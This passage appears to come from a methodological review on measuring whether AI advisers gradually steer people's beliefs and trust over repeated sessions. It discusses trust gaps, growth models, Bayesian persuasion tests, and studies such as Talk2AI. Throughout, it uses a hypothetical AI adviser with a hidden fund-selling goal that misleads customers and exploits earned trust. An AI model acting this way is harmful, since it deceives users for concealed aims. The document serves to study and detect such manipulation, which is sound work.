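People in the memory and survey conditions accepted 0.12 and 0.17 more impossible suggestions, respectively, than the control group, but neither difference was significant. The memory group accepted 0.48 more plausible suggestions than the control group, but accepting more good suggestions is not over-reliance, and this result came from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for the number of tests.

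The answer key is also doubtful. Its "impossible" uses include picking a deadbolt lock and replacing a compass needle, which a magnetised steel paperclip can do. A participant who copied those answers may have known that they were possible. The task was also very different from relationship advice, and participants did it only once, so it cannot show whether reliance grew over the five days.

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder AI

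Kirk and colleagues varied the AI's warmth directly. In their trial, 2,028 UK adults talked with Meta's Llama 3.1 model for five to 10 minutes every weekday. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity, to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship. Its behaviour ranged from cold and formal to expressing emotions, claiming experiences of its own and showing a personal interest in the user. This vector, which changes the AI's style, is different from a steering effect, which is a change in people.

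The researchers compared people who had a relationship-seeking AI with those who had a relationship-avoiding one, using scales from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Difference due to relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| Perceived understanding and connection | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Reliance | +2.7 points |
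| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 points |

An AI's style can affect closeness and dependence without affecting reliance much. A moderately relationship-seeking AI had the strongest effects, and making it even warmer reduced its appeal.

Over the month, sadness at the end of the week rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, while perceived understanding fell by 1.7. In the Google DeepMind trial, by contrast, closeness rose over five days. The two trials used different models and questions, so their results may not conflict, but they do show that it isn't safe to assume closeness grows with use.

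Kirk and colleagues interpret their results as an early sign of dependence, in which people want something more while enjoying it less. They sorted participants by whether wanting (measured as sadness at parting from the AI) and liking rose or fell, and 23.0 per cent wanted the AI more but liked it less. By calculation, wanting rose in 68.2 per cent of participants and liking fell in 41.1 per cent. If the two changes were unrelated, about 28 per cent would show both, which is more than the 23.0 per cent observed.

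The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence. Relationship-seeking AI increased the share of people with this pattern by about one in 23, according to a one-sided test (p = 0.025). This pattern of answers is not a diagnosis. A month with the relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health, compared with a month with the relationship-avoiding one.

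At the end, people could also choose to spend some extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and about 44 per cent did. Their average sadness rating was 65.6, against 35.9 for those who left without a goodbye, which suggests that the rating reflects a real feeling. But relationship-seeking AI did not significantly increase goodbyes overall, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, some perhaps just to be polite.

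Part of this trial could help test whether closeness makes people easier to persuade. Half of the participants discussed political issues with an AI that always argued in favour of a policy, and they rated their support for the policy before and after each conversation. If the warmer AI changed people's views no more than the colder one in the first week but much more in the fourth, closeness would be a plausible explanation. The test would have been stronger if the AI had argued against the policies for half of the participants.

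### Heavy use and dependence

In another four-week trial, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, neutral voice or engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). The outcomes included loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use.

Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to reduce emotional dependence. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, emotional conversations increased reliance by 8.6 points compared with political ones. The dependence and reliance findings are compatible because they involve different comparison conversations and different outcomes, but they could appear to conflict if a researcher treated reliance and dependence as the same thing.

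People who used the chatbot most each day reported more loneliness and more dependence. The study randomly assigned the kind of chatbot but not the time people spent with it, so lonely people may have used it more. People who trusted the chatbot more also tended to become more dependent on it, but this too could reflect a difference between people rather than an effect of trust.

### When the meaning of a question changes

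Comparing trust scores from the first and last sessions assumes that people understand the question the same way both times. A change in that understanding is called a response shift. For example, a new customer may rate her trust in an AI adviser at 60 out of 100 because it gets the charges right. After two weeks, she may think that trust also depends on the adviser telling her when a fund is wrong for her. If she rates it 60 again, both her opinion of the adviser and her standard for trust may have risen.

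One way to detect this is to ask her at the end to re-rate her initial trust by her present standard. If she now rates it 45, her trust has risen by 15 points on the new standard, although her two original ratings show no change. However, memory is unreliable, and someone who likes the adviser now may exaggerate how sceptical she used to be.

A change in the questionnaire or the situation can change what a score means. Before the first session, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues asked how comfortable people would be seeking advice from "an AI chatbot", with ChatGPT and Gemini as examples. Afterwards they asked about the chatbot each person had used. A rise could mean that people had become more comfortable with AI advisers in general, or that they preferred this chatbot to the ones they had imagined.

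Kirk and colleagues kept their wording about sadness the same, but the end of the week's conversations meant a weekend's break in the first three weeks and losing the AI for good in the fourth. The final week accounted for the rise in sadness, so the rise may reflect a bigger loss rather than a growing attachment. This change was the same for everyone, so it does not explain why sadness rose slightly faster with the warmer AI.

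For scales with several items, researchers can test measurement invariance, the property that a scale measures the same thing, on the same metric, at each session. They assume that each answer depends on an underlying level of trust:

answer = intercept + loading × trust + random error

The loading is how much the answer rises for each extra point of trust, and the intercept is the answer expected when trust is zero. There are three levels of invariance, each stricter than the last:

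- Configural invariance requires the same items to belong together at each session.
- Metric invariance also requires each item to keep the same loading, so that a point of trust has the same effect on the answer.
- Scalar invariance also requires each item to keep the same intercept. Only then can researchers compare average scores over time.

Suppose a three-item trust scale includes "the AI understands me", with an intercept of 0 and a loading of 0.8. A customer whose underlying trust is 5 would rate that item 4. By the fifth session the AI remembers her name and plans, so she rates the item 5.2, although she trusts the AI no more than before. Her average over the three items rises by 0.4. Scalar invariance has failed because the item's intercept rose from 0 to 1.2, and a researcher who looked only at the averages would report growing trust.

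The same answer of 5.2 could arise if the intercept stayed at 0 and the loading rose to 1.04. Metric invariance would then fail, and the size of the error would depend on how much someone trusts the AI. A person's answer would rise by 0.72 if her trust is 3 and by 1.44 if it is 6. If the other two items have not changed, the researcher can use them to estimate the real change in trust.

Researchers can't run this test on a single question, such as the overlapping circles or the item on sadness at parting. Randomly assigning people to groups offers some protection, because a response shift that is the same in every group cancels out. But the shift won't cancel out if one AI changes the meaning of the question more than another, as a manipulative adviser might by repeatedly telling a customer that "trust means not needing to check". Researchers should therefore test invariance between groups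 as well as between sessions.

### Trust compared with reliability

A perfectly measured rise in trust still would not separate manipulation from good service, which also earns trust. The useful question is how much someone trusts the AI compared with how reliable it is, and researchers can answer it by recording which correct and incorrect advice she accepts:

discernment = share of correct advice accepted − share of incorrect advice accepted

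trust gap = share of all advice accepted − share of all advice that was correct

Suppose an adviser gives a customer 50 pieces of advice in a week, and 40 are correct. The table shows her first week and two ways her fourth week might go.

| Week | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice accepted | Discernment | Trust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 of 40 | 4 of 10 | 20 points | −24 points |
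| Fourth, if she has learned to judge the advice | 36 of 40 | 3 of 10 | 60 points | −2 points |
| Fourth, if she has stopped checking | 36 of 40 | 9 of 10 | 0 points | +10 points |

She might rate her trust at 85 in either version of the fourth week. Researchers need both numbers, because someone who accepted 80 per cent of both the correct and the incorrect advice would have a trust gap of zero and no discernment.

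Low discernment does not necessarily leave her worse off. If rejecting incorrect advice counts as a good decision, she makes 30 good decisions in the first week and 37 in the version of the fourth week where she has stopped checking. Following an adviser who is usually right can be sensible for someone with no time to check, but it would leave her with little defence if the company changed the adviser's goal.

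To calculate these numbers, researchers need advice whose correctness they can establish, unlike some of the paperclip suggestions. They also need to ask for people's own answers before showing them the advice, since accepting advice they already agreed with shows no reliance. The AI has to give both correct and incorrect advice. Experiments with assistants that are consistently wrong can measure how much bad advice people accept, but not whether they would have accepted good advice more often.

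A trust gap averaged over all subjects can hide excess trust in the advice that serves an AI's hidden goal. Suppose the fund-selling AI gives 95 correct answers out of 100 on tax, budgeting and pensions, but only two out of 10 about its own fund, so it is right 88 per cent of the time overall. A customer who accepts 88 per cent of its advice on every subject has an overall trust gap of zero, but her gap on the fund is 68 points. Researchers who know the hidden goal can calculate the gap separately for advice that serves it, and compare it with the gap on the same subject among customers whose adviser has no hidden goal.

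## Belief trajectories across sessions

The customer of the fund-selling AI rated her willingness to invest at 40 before the first conversation and at 55 after the fifth. Her rating might have risen by three points each time, jumped by 15 points on the first day, or changed only in the last conversation. Researchers can distinguish these cases from her belief trajectory, the sequence of her ratings across turns or sessions. The trajectory alone doesn't show whether the AI steered her, because honest teaching can produce the same sequence.

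### Pace, decay and accumulation

Suppose that researchers randomly give the adviser one of two opposite goals and calculate the steering effect after every session. The effect could reach 10 points in several ways:

| Path | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Early | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Late | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

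A study that surveyed people only before the first session and after the last would find a 10-point change in all three cases. A developer who tested the model in a single conversation would find more than half of the effect on the early path and none of it on the late one. An AI that has to earn trust before exploiting it would probably produce a late path, but so would an adviser that didn't mention the fund until the fifth session. Researchers would have to read the transcripts to tell which had happened.

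Influence can also fade between sessions:

effect after a session = share retained × effect after the previous session + new gain

If each conversation adds four points and half of the accumulated effect fades before the next one, the steering effect is 4, 6, 7, 7.5 and 7.75 points after sessions one through five. It never exceeds eight points, however many sessions follow, because at that level the loss between sessions equals the gain from the next conversation. If nothing faded, the effect would be 20 points after five sessions.

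A researcher who surveyed people only after each session would see the growth slow and might conclude that the AI was running out of arguments. Surveying them before each session as well would show that every conversation still added four points. The follow-up surveys by Lin, Hackenburg and their colleagues measured how much of one conversation's effect remained, so they cannot show how effects accumulate over several conversations.

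Trajectories also show differences between people that an average hides. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, then had GPT-5 argue for the other side. In the standard version of the study, participants rated the statement again after each of the AI's four messages. A clustering algorithm sorted 84 trajectories into two groups. On average, the 44 people in one group moved about four points towards the AI's position, while the 40 in the other finished about 44 points closer to it. Theறsecond group moved a long way early in the conversation, then drifted part of the way back. The average for all 84 people, about 23 points, describes neither group well.

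The algorithm, k-means, divides any data into as many groups as researchers ask for, so the result does not establish that there are two kinds of people. Regression to the mean may account for some of the early movement, because the AI always argued against a person's first rating, but probably not all of it, since people changed significantly less when they discussed an unrelated topic. Each participant had only one short conversation, so the early jump and partial return took place within minutes and may not resemble what happens over weeks.

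### A growth model for steering

A growth model summarises many people's trajectories with a few numbers. For a study with two opposite goals, it can take this form:

Y = b0 + b1·t + b2·g·t + person effects + error

Y is a person's rating, and t is the number of sessions she has completed. The AI's goal, g, is +1 if it is trying to sell the fund and −1 if it is trying to keep her money in savings. The average starting rating is b0. Each session shifts both groups' average ratings by b1, the common drift, and shifts each group by a further b2 in opposite directions, so b2 is the steering effect per session. The model has no term for a starting difference between the groups because the goals are assigned at random.

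The earlier example, in which ratings rose by 12 points with one goal and fell by eight with the other, might look like this over five sessions:

| | Before | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average with selling goal | 40 | 42.4 | 44.8 | 47.2 | 49.6 | 52 |
| Average with savings goal | 40 | 38.4 | 36.8 | 35.2 | 33.6 | 32 |
| Half the difference | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

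Ratings rise by 2.4 points per session in the selling group, so b1 + b2 = 2.4. They fall by 1.6 points per session in the savings group, so b1 − b2 = −1.6. Therefore b1 = 0.4 and b2 = 2. After five sessions, the steering effect is 5 × 2 = 10 points, or half the final difference between the groups.

The model uses all six ratings from each person, so an odd answer on the last day distorts the result less than it would distort a before-and-after score. The person effects let customers differ in their starting level and rate of change. A researcher who left out the differences in rate would treat one person's steady climb as several independent pieces of evidence and report b2 with too much confidence.

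A straight line can also hide when beliefs changed. The best-fitting line has a slope of 1.8 points per session for both the early path and the late path in the first table, although one AI produced most of its effect on the first day and the other on the last. Researchers can avoid this by estimating a separate steering effect for every session, but each estimate is less precise than a single slope.

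### A test based on rational updating

The growth model requires researchers to randomise the AI's goal. Economists have developed a test that uses only the trajectories, so it might seem able to detect manipulation without a comparison group.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, ask whether a person changes her beliefs as a Bayesian would. A Bayesian revises the probability of a claim according to how much more likely the new evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Let p be the probability that a customer gives to a claim such as "this fund will beat a savings account over the next year". The test compares two quantities:

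movement = sum of the squared changes in p

uncertainty reduction = starting p(1 − p) − final p(1 − p)

Uncertainty, p(1 − p), peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls to zero when p is 0 or 1. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction, so someone who keeps changing her mind should, on average, end up correspondingly more certain. The equality holds because a Bayesian's belief today is the average of the beliefs she might hold tomorrow. If she expected to assign a claim a higher probability tomorrow, she would have reason to raise it now.

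Suppose a customer's belief rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in four steps of 0.1. Movement is the sum of the squared changes, 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. Her uncertainty, p(1 − p), falls from 0.25 to 0.09, a reduction of 0.16, which is four times the movement.

A perfectly rational customer could follow this suspicious-looking path. Suppose the fund will beat savings unless an auditor discovers a fraud, and an honest adviser reports the latest audit in each conversation. Each clean audit raises her belief a little, and a discovered fraud would reduce it to zero. With the right chances of discovery, five customers in nine would climb from 0.5 to 0.9 in exactly these steps. The other four would fall to zero, and their large drops would make average movement equal average uncertainty reduction across all customers. Augenblick and Rabin use a similar example, in which a politician will win an election unless he makes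 a gaffe.

One person's path can therefore fail the test only by moving too much, and only in extreme cases. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian who starts at 0.5 and eventually learns the truth has less than a 5 per cent chance of total movement (the sum of squared changes in belief) above about 2.07. They suspect that the true threshold is nearer 1.31. A person whose belief changed by 0.1 in every session would need more than 200 sessions to reach 2.07, so a study with five sessions has to average over many people.

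Even then, the test is badly suited to detecting steering. Each change in belief contributes the following amount to the difference between movement and uncertainty reduction:

(1 − 2p) × change in p

Here p is the belief before the change. For the climb from 0.5 to 0.9, the four contributions are 0, −0.02, −0.04 and −0.06, totalling −0.12. For a climb from 0.1 to 0.5 in the same steps, they are 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, totalling +0.20. An AI that raises everyone's belief at the same pace therefore seems to cause too little movement in people who started at 0.5 and too much in people who started at 0.1. In a group that includes both, the two errors can cancel out.

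The test also fails when an AI moves everyone from 0.5 to 0.75 in a single conversation. Movement and uncertainty reduction are then both 0.0625, which is a perfect pass, but we would not expect a group of Bayesians starting from an accurate 0.5 to all move the same way. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge this gap and say that other tests are better at detecting drift towards one particular conclusion, which is what a hidden goal would cause.

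The test is also hard to apply because it needs the probability of something that is either true or false, whereas most studies of AI persuasion measure how much people support a policy or want to buy something. Augenblick and Rabin prove that when a quantity has no known scale, any sequence of expectations about it, however volatile, could be common among rational people.

Random variation in people's answers is also a problem because it adds an average of 2σ² per step to the excess movement, where σ is the standard deviation of that variation at each survey. With a standard deviation of 0.1, or 10 points on a 100-point scale, that comes to 0.08 over four steps, which is twice the movement produced by the customer's whole climb from 0.5 to 0.9.

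People also fail the test when no one is manipulating them. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters of geopolitical events and found 20 per cent more movement than uncertainty reduction. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, found movement equal to 518 per cent of uncertainty reduction in a survey of Americans' wage expectations, and their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the excess. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A customer who hears a series of minor facts about a fund might therefore change her mind too much even if her adviser is honest.

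### Bayesian persuasion and the effect of concealment

The same theory leads to a more useful prediction about a group's average belief. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) consider a persuader who chooses what evidence to produce and must report the result truthfully. The audience knows how the persuader chose the evidence, and both sides start with the same belief (a shared prior). Under these conditions, the persuader cannot raise or lower the audience's average belief, because results that raise it must be balanced by results that lower it.

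In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor designs an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and incriminates three-sevenths of the innocent. Incriminating evidence then appears in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60 per cent of cases, and half of those defendants are guilty. The judge's belief rises to 0.5 in those cases and falls to zero in the rest, so its average is still 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. But she convicts 60 per cent of defendants, compared with none with no investigation and 30 per cent with one that reveals the whole truth.

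A persuader can change what people do without changing their average belief, by getting many of them just past the threshold for acting. Studies therefore need to record decisions and the spread of beliefs as well as the average belief.

The judge's average belief stays at 0.3 because she knows the prosecutor's goal and discounts the evidence. People who don't know a persuader's goal don't apply that discount. Suppose half of all funds are good. An honest adviser and an adviser on commission both recommend every good fund, but the honest adviser also recommends 20 per cent of the bad ones by mistake, while the adviser on commission recommends 80 per cent of them. With either adviser, a customer who hears no recommendation knows that the fund is bad, so her belief that it is good falls to zero.

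| Adviser | Who the customer thinks it is | Funds recommended | Her belief after a recommendation | Her average belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 60% | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| On commission | On commission | 90% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| On commission | Honest | 90% | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The customer reasons perfectly in all three rows. When she knows about the commission, she gives the seller's recommendations little weight. When she doesn't, she gives them the weight an honest adviser's would deserve, and her average belief rises from 0.50 to 0.75.

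Repeated sessions give a client more chances to notice that she is being steered. Suppose she starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that her AI adviser is on commission, and it recommends five different funds in a row. An adviser on commission would do this 59 per cent of the time and an honest one 8 per cent of the time, so her suspicion should rise to about 46 per cent. The steering effect might then grow for a few sessions and shrink later. A cleverer adviser on commission could prevent this by criticising some funds that pay it nothing.

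Real audiences discount a persuader's claims less than the theory assumes. The voters in Lin and colleagues' election study changed their views even though they knew the AI's aim, so a shift in the average belief doesn't prove that the persuader hid anything.

### When most people start out misinformed

The main objection to using average movement as a sign of manipulation is that honest information also moves the average when most people share a mistaken prior. Suppose a fund's charges are lower than most, but customers on average give this a probability of only 0.3. An adviser who shows them an accurate price list will raise that average almost to 1 without manipulating anyone.

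Augenblick and Rabin make the same point about their own test, noting that a person with a wrong starting belief will tend to move toward the right one. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study persuasion between people who start with different beliefs. In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to put more effort into a policy and can influence him only through a public trial of it. If the two share a prior, no trial can benefit the politician on average. But if the politician is more optimistic than the bureaucrat, he may expect an honest trial to win the bureaucrat over.

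Randomising the direction of the AI's goal answers the objection. If both the selling adviser and the savings adviser show customers the price list, both groups become better informed and their ratings rise together. In the growth model, b1 captures that shared rise, and b2 captures only the movement that depends on the AI's goal.

Even with this solution, if only the selling adviser mentions the low charges, b2 includes the effect of that true and relevant fact, because the AI's goal determined who heard it. Researchers therefore still need an open-advocate condition.

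### Four weekly conversations in Talk2AI

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to follow people's opinions through repeated conversations with an AI. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults had four weekly conversations about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or Mistral, and both the model and the topic stayed the same throughout. The participant and the AI each sent 10 messages per conversation. Participants had to write at least 50 words in their first message, and the website suggested ways to challenge the AI's replies.

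After every conversation, participants answered four questions on a 100-point scale:

| Outcome | Question |
|---|---|
| Conviction | How convinced are you of your initial arguments? |
| Self-reported change | How much has this conversation changed your opinion on the topic? |
| Humanness | How much did it feel like you were talking with a human? |
| Hypothetical donation | If you had €100 and could give some to an association that deals with the topic, how much would you keep? |

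The researchers call these conversations persuasive, but they did not assign the models a side to argue. They gave the models hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the participant's opening message, keep later replies to about 100 words and never let the participant change the subject. An AI that looks for fallacies will tend to push back against whatever someone believes, which might weaken opinions on both sides without moving the average towards either.

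In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) sorted people's answers into five categories, from 10 or below to 90 or above, and counted how often people moved from one category to another between sessions. They compared these counts with those from a version of the data that kept each person's first answer and shuffled the later ones.

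People stayed in the same category more often than in the shuffled data, and they generally jumped between distant categories less often. The median change between sessions was about 10 points. Many participants began highly convinced of their initial arguments and rarely became much less convinced. Self-reported change varied more, with many answers between 60 and 90.

The wording of the questions makes these trajectories hard to interpret. Someone who reports a change of 70 after every conversation stays in the same category all month, even though she is reporting that her opinion changed considerably each week. She is not asked in which direction it changed, so one week's change might have cancelled out another's. "Your initial arguments" could mean what she wrote in the first week or what she wrote at the start of that day's conversation. If she read it the second way, she could change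 her position gradually and still report complete conviction every time.

The stability may also be weak evidence about the AI. The researchers' description doesn't specify whether they shuffled answers between people. If they did, lasting differences between participants, such as one person always answering 95 and another always 50, would be enough to make participants seem anchored. The broad categories would also miss many small movements, such as a fall from 85 to 65 over four weeks.

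Carrillo and colleagues then tried to predict the answers from 58 features, including age, personality, trust in language models and the emotional tone of the messages. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and a growth model with a separate starting level for each person.

| Outcome | Variation predicted by the random forest | Variation explained by measured features in the growth model |
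|---|---|---|
| Humanness | 44% | 21.4% |
| Self-reported change | 34% | 17.4% |
| Conviction | 26% | 11.1% |
| Hypothetical donation | 24% | 5.5% |

The donation was the hardest answer to predict, and Carrillo and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that language models straightforwardly drive behaviour. But nobody actually paid anything, and these percentages measure how well the features account for differences between answers, not how much the AI influenced them. If the AI had led every participant to give €10 more, its effect would have been large, but the features would have been no better at predicting who gave what.

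People with more trust in language models reported more opinion change. The trust scale passed a test of measurement invariance over the four sessions, so its scores are probably comparable over time. However, the researchers did not randomise trust, and trusting people may be more willing to credit an AI with changing their minds. The claim in the paper's title, that language models can persuade only susceptible people, is stronger than this evidence supports.

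Talk2AI's growth model includes time, the assigned AI model, the topic and many personal characteristics, but it can't include b2 because the AI had no randomised goal. The study also had no group that answered the questions without talking to an AI. It didn't collect numerical ratings of people's opinions before the first conversation, so the trajectory leaves out any change from the first session. The final sample includes only people who completed all four sessions.

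The researchers could have measured steering with a modest change to the design. They could have asked participants to rate a specific climate policy before the first session, then told the AI to argue for it with half of them and against it with the rest. If changes in ratings varied as much as Shen and colleagues found after one conversation, a study with 770 people would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a steering effect of about 2.2 points by the end of the month. Changes over four weeks probably vary more, so the effect would have to be somewhat larger for the same chance of detection.

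### Composite measures of vulnerability and recovery

Some researchers combine several outcomes into one index and track it over time. Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) did this in *When LLMs Manipulate* with 120 people, who each completed 12 tasks in a session of about 40 minutes. Some of the AI's responses appealed to authority, emotional urgency, popular opinion or the common good, while others were neutral. The researchers assessed the effects immediately, after 24 hours and after one week.

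Their Behavioral Vulnerability Index has this form:

vulnerability = α₁ × compliance + α₂ × (1 − trust calibration) + α₃ × emotional reactivity

The paper does not give values for the three weights, so other researchers cannot reproduce the scores. "Trust calibration" is also ambiguous. The appendix defines it as the change in a person's trust in AI from before the interaction to after it, so an AI that makes people more trusting lowers their vulnerability score. The name suggests a different measure, how well a person's trust matches the AI's reliability, and with that measure it would make sense for vulnerability to fall as calibration rises.

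Suppose all three weights are one-third. One person scores 0.6 for compliance, 0.2 for trust calibration and 0.4 for emotional reactivity. The index subtracts trust calibration from 1, so her vulnerability is (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.6. A second person has the same emotional reactivity, but she complies more often (0.9) and has come to trust the AI much more (0.8), so her vulnerability is (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.5. The index ranks the second person as less vulnerable, although the AI has influenced her more.

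The average index was 0.58 for appeals to authority and 0.22 for neutral responses. Asif and colleagues also calculated how much of the effect persisted after a week and how quickly people recovered:

| Type of response | Vulnerability | Persistence after one week | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Emotional urgency | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Popular opinion | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
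| Common good | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Neutral | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Neutral responses had a persistence score of 0.32 even though they involved no manipulation, which shows why a control group is necessary. About half of the score for authority might therefore have nothing to do with manipulation. It is also unclear how the researchers separated the conditions a week later, because the same people had seen both manipulative and neutral responses. If someone's trust in AI was still high after seven days, any of the 12 tasks could have been the cause.

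The recovery rate comes from a model based on the spread of disease, in which people are susceptible, influenced or recovered. Asif and colleagues report that recovery was 28 per cent slower after three or more manipulative interactions, which would be important evidence that the effects of manipulation accumulate. But the term for repeated exposure in their equations removes people from the influenced group without adding them to either other group, so on its own it would make influence disappear faster. Three measurements over a week are also very little data for estimating the model's several rates.

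The paper's statistics are also inconsistent. The paper gives the correlation between the intensity of manipulation and the vulnerability index as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another, which would mean that intensity accounts for about half of the variation in vulnerability or about four-fifths of it. One figure may come from individual responses and the other from group averages, which usually correlate more strongly, but the paper does not explain the difference. It also reports that differences between the conditions account for 41 per cent of the relevant variation (partial eta squared), but the accompanying F statistic implies about 19 per cent.

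A composite index is especially risky for studying gradual influence because its parts may change at different speeds. If a customer became calmer about the fund over five sessions while following more and more of the adviser's suggestions, her falling emotional reactivity could offset her rising compliance and leave the index flat. Plotting each outcome separately would show both changes.

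## Whether the change is accurate and survives disclosure of the goal

A customer whose willingness to invest rises by 15 points may have learned something true or been misled. Researchers can study this with an accuracy test, which checks whether an AI persuades people more easily of true claims than of false ones. They can also use an endorsement test, which checks whether people stand by the change after being told about the adviser's hidden goal and allowed to reconsider.

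### The truth advantage

In an accuracy test, researchers pick a question with a known answer and randomly instruct the AI to argue for the right answer or a wrong one. If people respond to evidence, the AI should be more convincing when it is right, because false claims are more likely to contradict each other or something the listener already knows. The truth advantage is the difference:

truth advantage = average change towards the AI's answer when it is true − average change towards the AI's answer when it is false

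Suppose a fund charges for early withdrawal, and customers rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that the fund does so. When the AI argues that there is a charge, the average rating rises by 20 points. When it argues that there isn't, the average falls by 12. The truth advantage is 20 − 12 = 8 points.

Because the two groups' AIs had opposite goals, the same figures also give a steering effect of (20 − (−12)) / 2 = 16 points and a common drift of (20 + (−12)) / 2 = 4 points towards the truth. When beliefs are scored this way, the truth advantage is always twice the common drift. Apart from this drift, the company can move customers 16 points in either direction, so the truth makes only a small difference. If the AI had moved people 16 points both ways, the truth advantage would have been zero. Some of the drift may come from thinking about the question a second time, so a no-contact group is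 useful here too.

Researchers can also calculate the truth advantage from the share of people who adopt the AI's answer. This version resembles discernment, but discernment compares the correct and incorrect advice an adviser happens to give, and the two kinds of advice may concern questions that differ in difficulty.

### Experiments with an assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. Each question had two possible answers, and participants rated their confidence in the one they chose. They then discussed five of the questions with an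 adviser for up to five minutes each.

In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, which also included human advisers. The table shows how many participants adopted the AI's answer in the fifth conversation.

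| Experiment | People | Participant's original answer to the fifth question | Learned the correct answers | AI previously always right | AI previously half right | AI previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 | Confident and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 97 | Confident and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
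| 4 | 140 | Confident, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. Feedback helped, but 61 per cent of unsure people still followed the consistently wrong AI. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40 per cent of these people would have changed their answers by chance.

To measure the truth advantage, the researchers pooled first and final conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and the truth of its answer was independent of its record. In these 677 conversations, people adopted the AI's answer 81 per cent of the time when it was true and 71 per cent when it was false. Almost all of the difference came from people who had been confident. The researchers' statistical model predicts these rates:

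| Confidence before the conversation | Adopt a true answer | Adopt a false answer | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

An unsure person is therefore about as easy to mislead as to correct, and people are more likely to ask an AI about things they're unsure of. Participants were at least 90 per cent confident in only 21 per cent of their original answers, and 45 per cent of those answers were wrong.

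The advantage might come from who the AI was talking with rather than from its arguments. It argued for the truth only with people who had been wrong, and for a falsehood only with people who had been right and may have known more about the subject. But the third experiment suggests that discussion exposed weaknesses in the false arguments. Some people in that experiment saw only a one-line hint giving the AI's answer. On the first four questions, among people who got no feedback, 25 per cent accepted a true hint and 32 per cent a false one, compared with 81 and 48 per cent of those who had a conversation.

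Another possibility is that a model argues best for the answer it would have given without instructions, which on these questions was usually the true one. The models abandoned their assigned answer in 8 per cent of the conversations where it was false, but in only one of the 1,467 where it was true. Jones and colleagues point out that the truth may have little advantage if a model's developers have biased it against the truth. A company selling a fund could bias its model this way deliberately.

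Human advisers had a larger truth advantage than GPT-5 in the final conversation, although the difference was not statistically significant. They persuaded 65 per cent of people when arguing for true answers and 33 per cent when arguing for false ones, while GPT-5 persuaded 78 and 63 per cent. If more persuasive advisers do have smaller truth advantages, the truth advantage will protect people less as models improve.

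### What an accuracy test can miss

A researcher who counts the factual claims in a conversation without checking them could mistake a misleading conversation for good teaching. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information, and that methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI made false statements in 94 per cent of the conversations in which it argued for a false answer.

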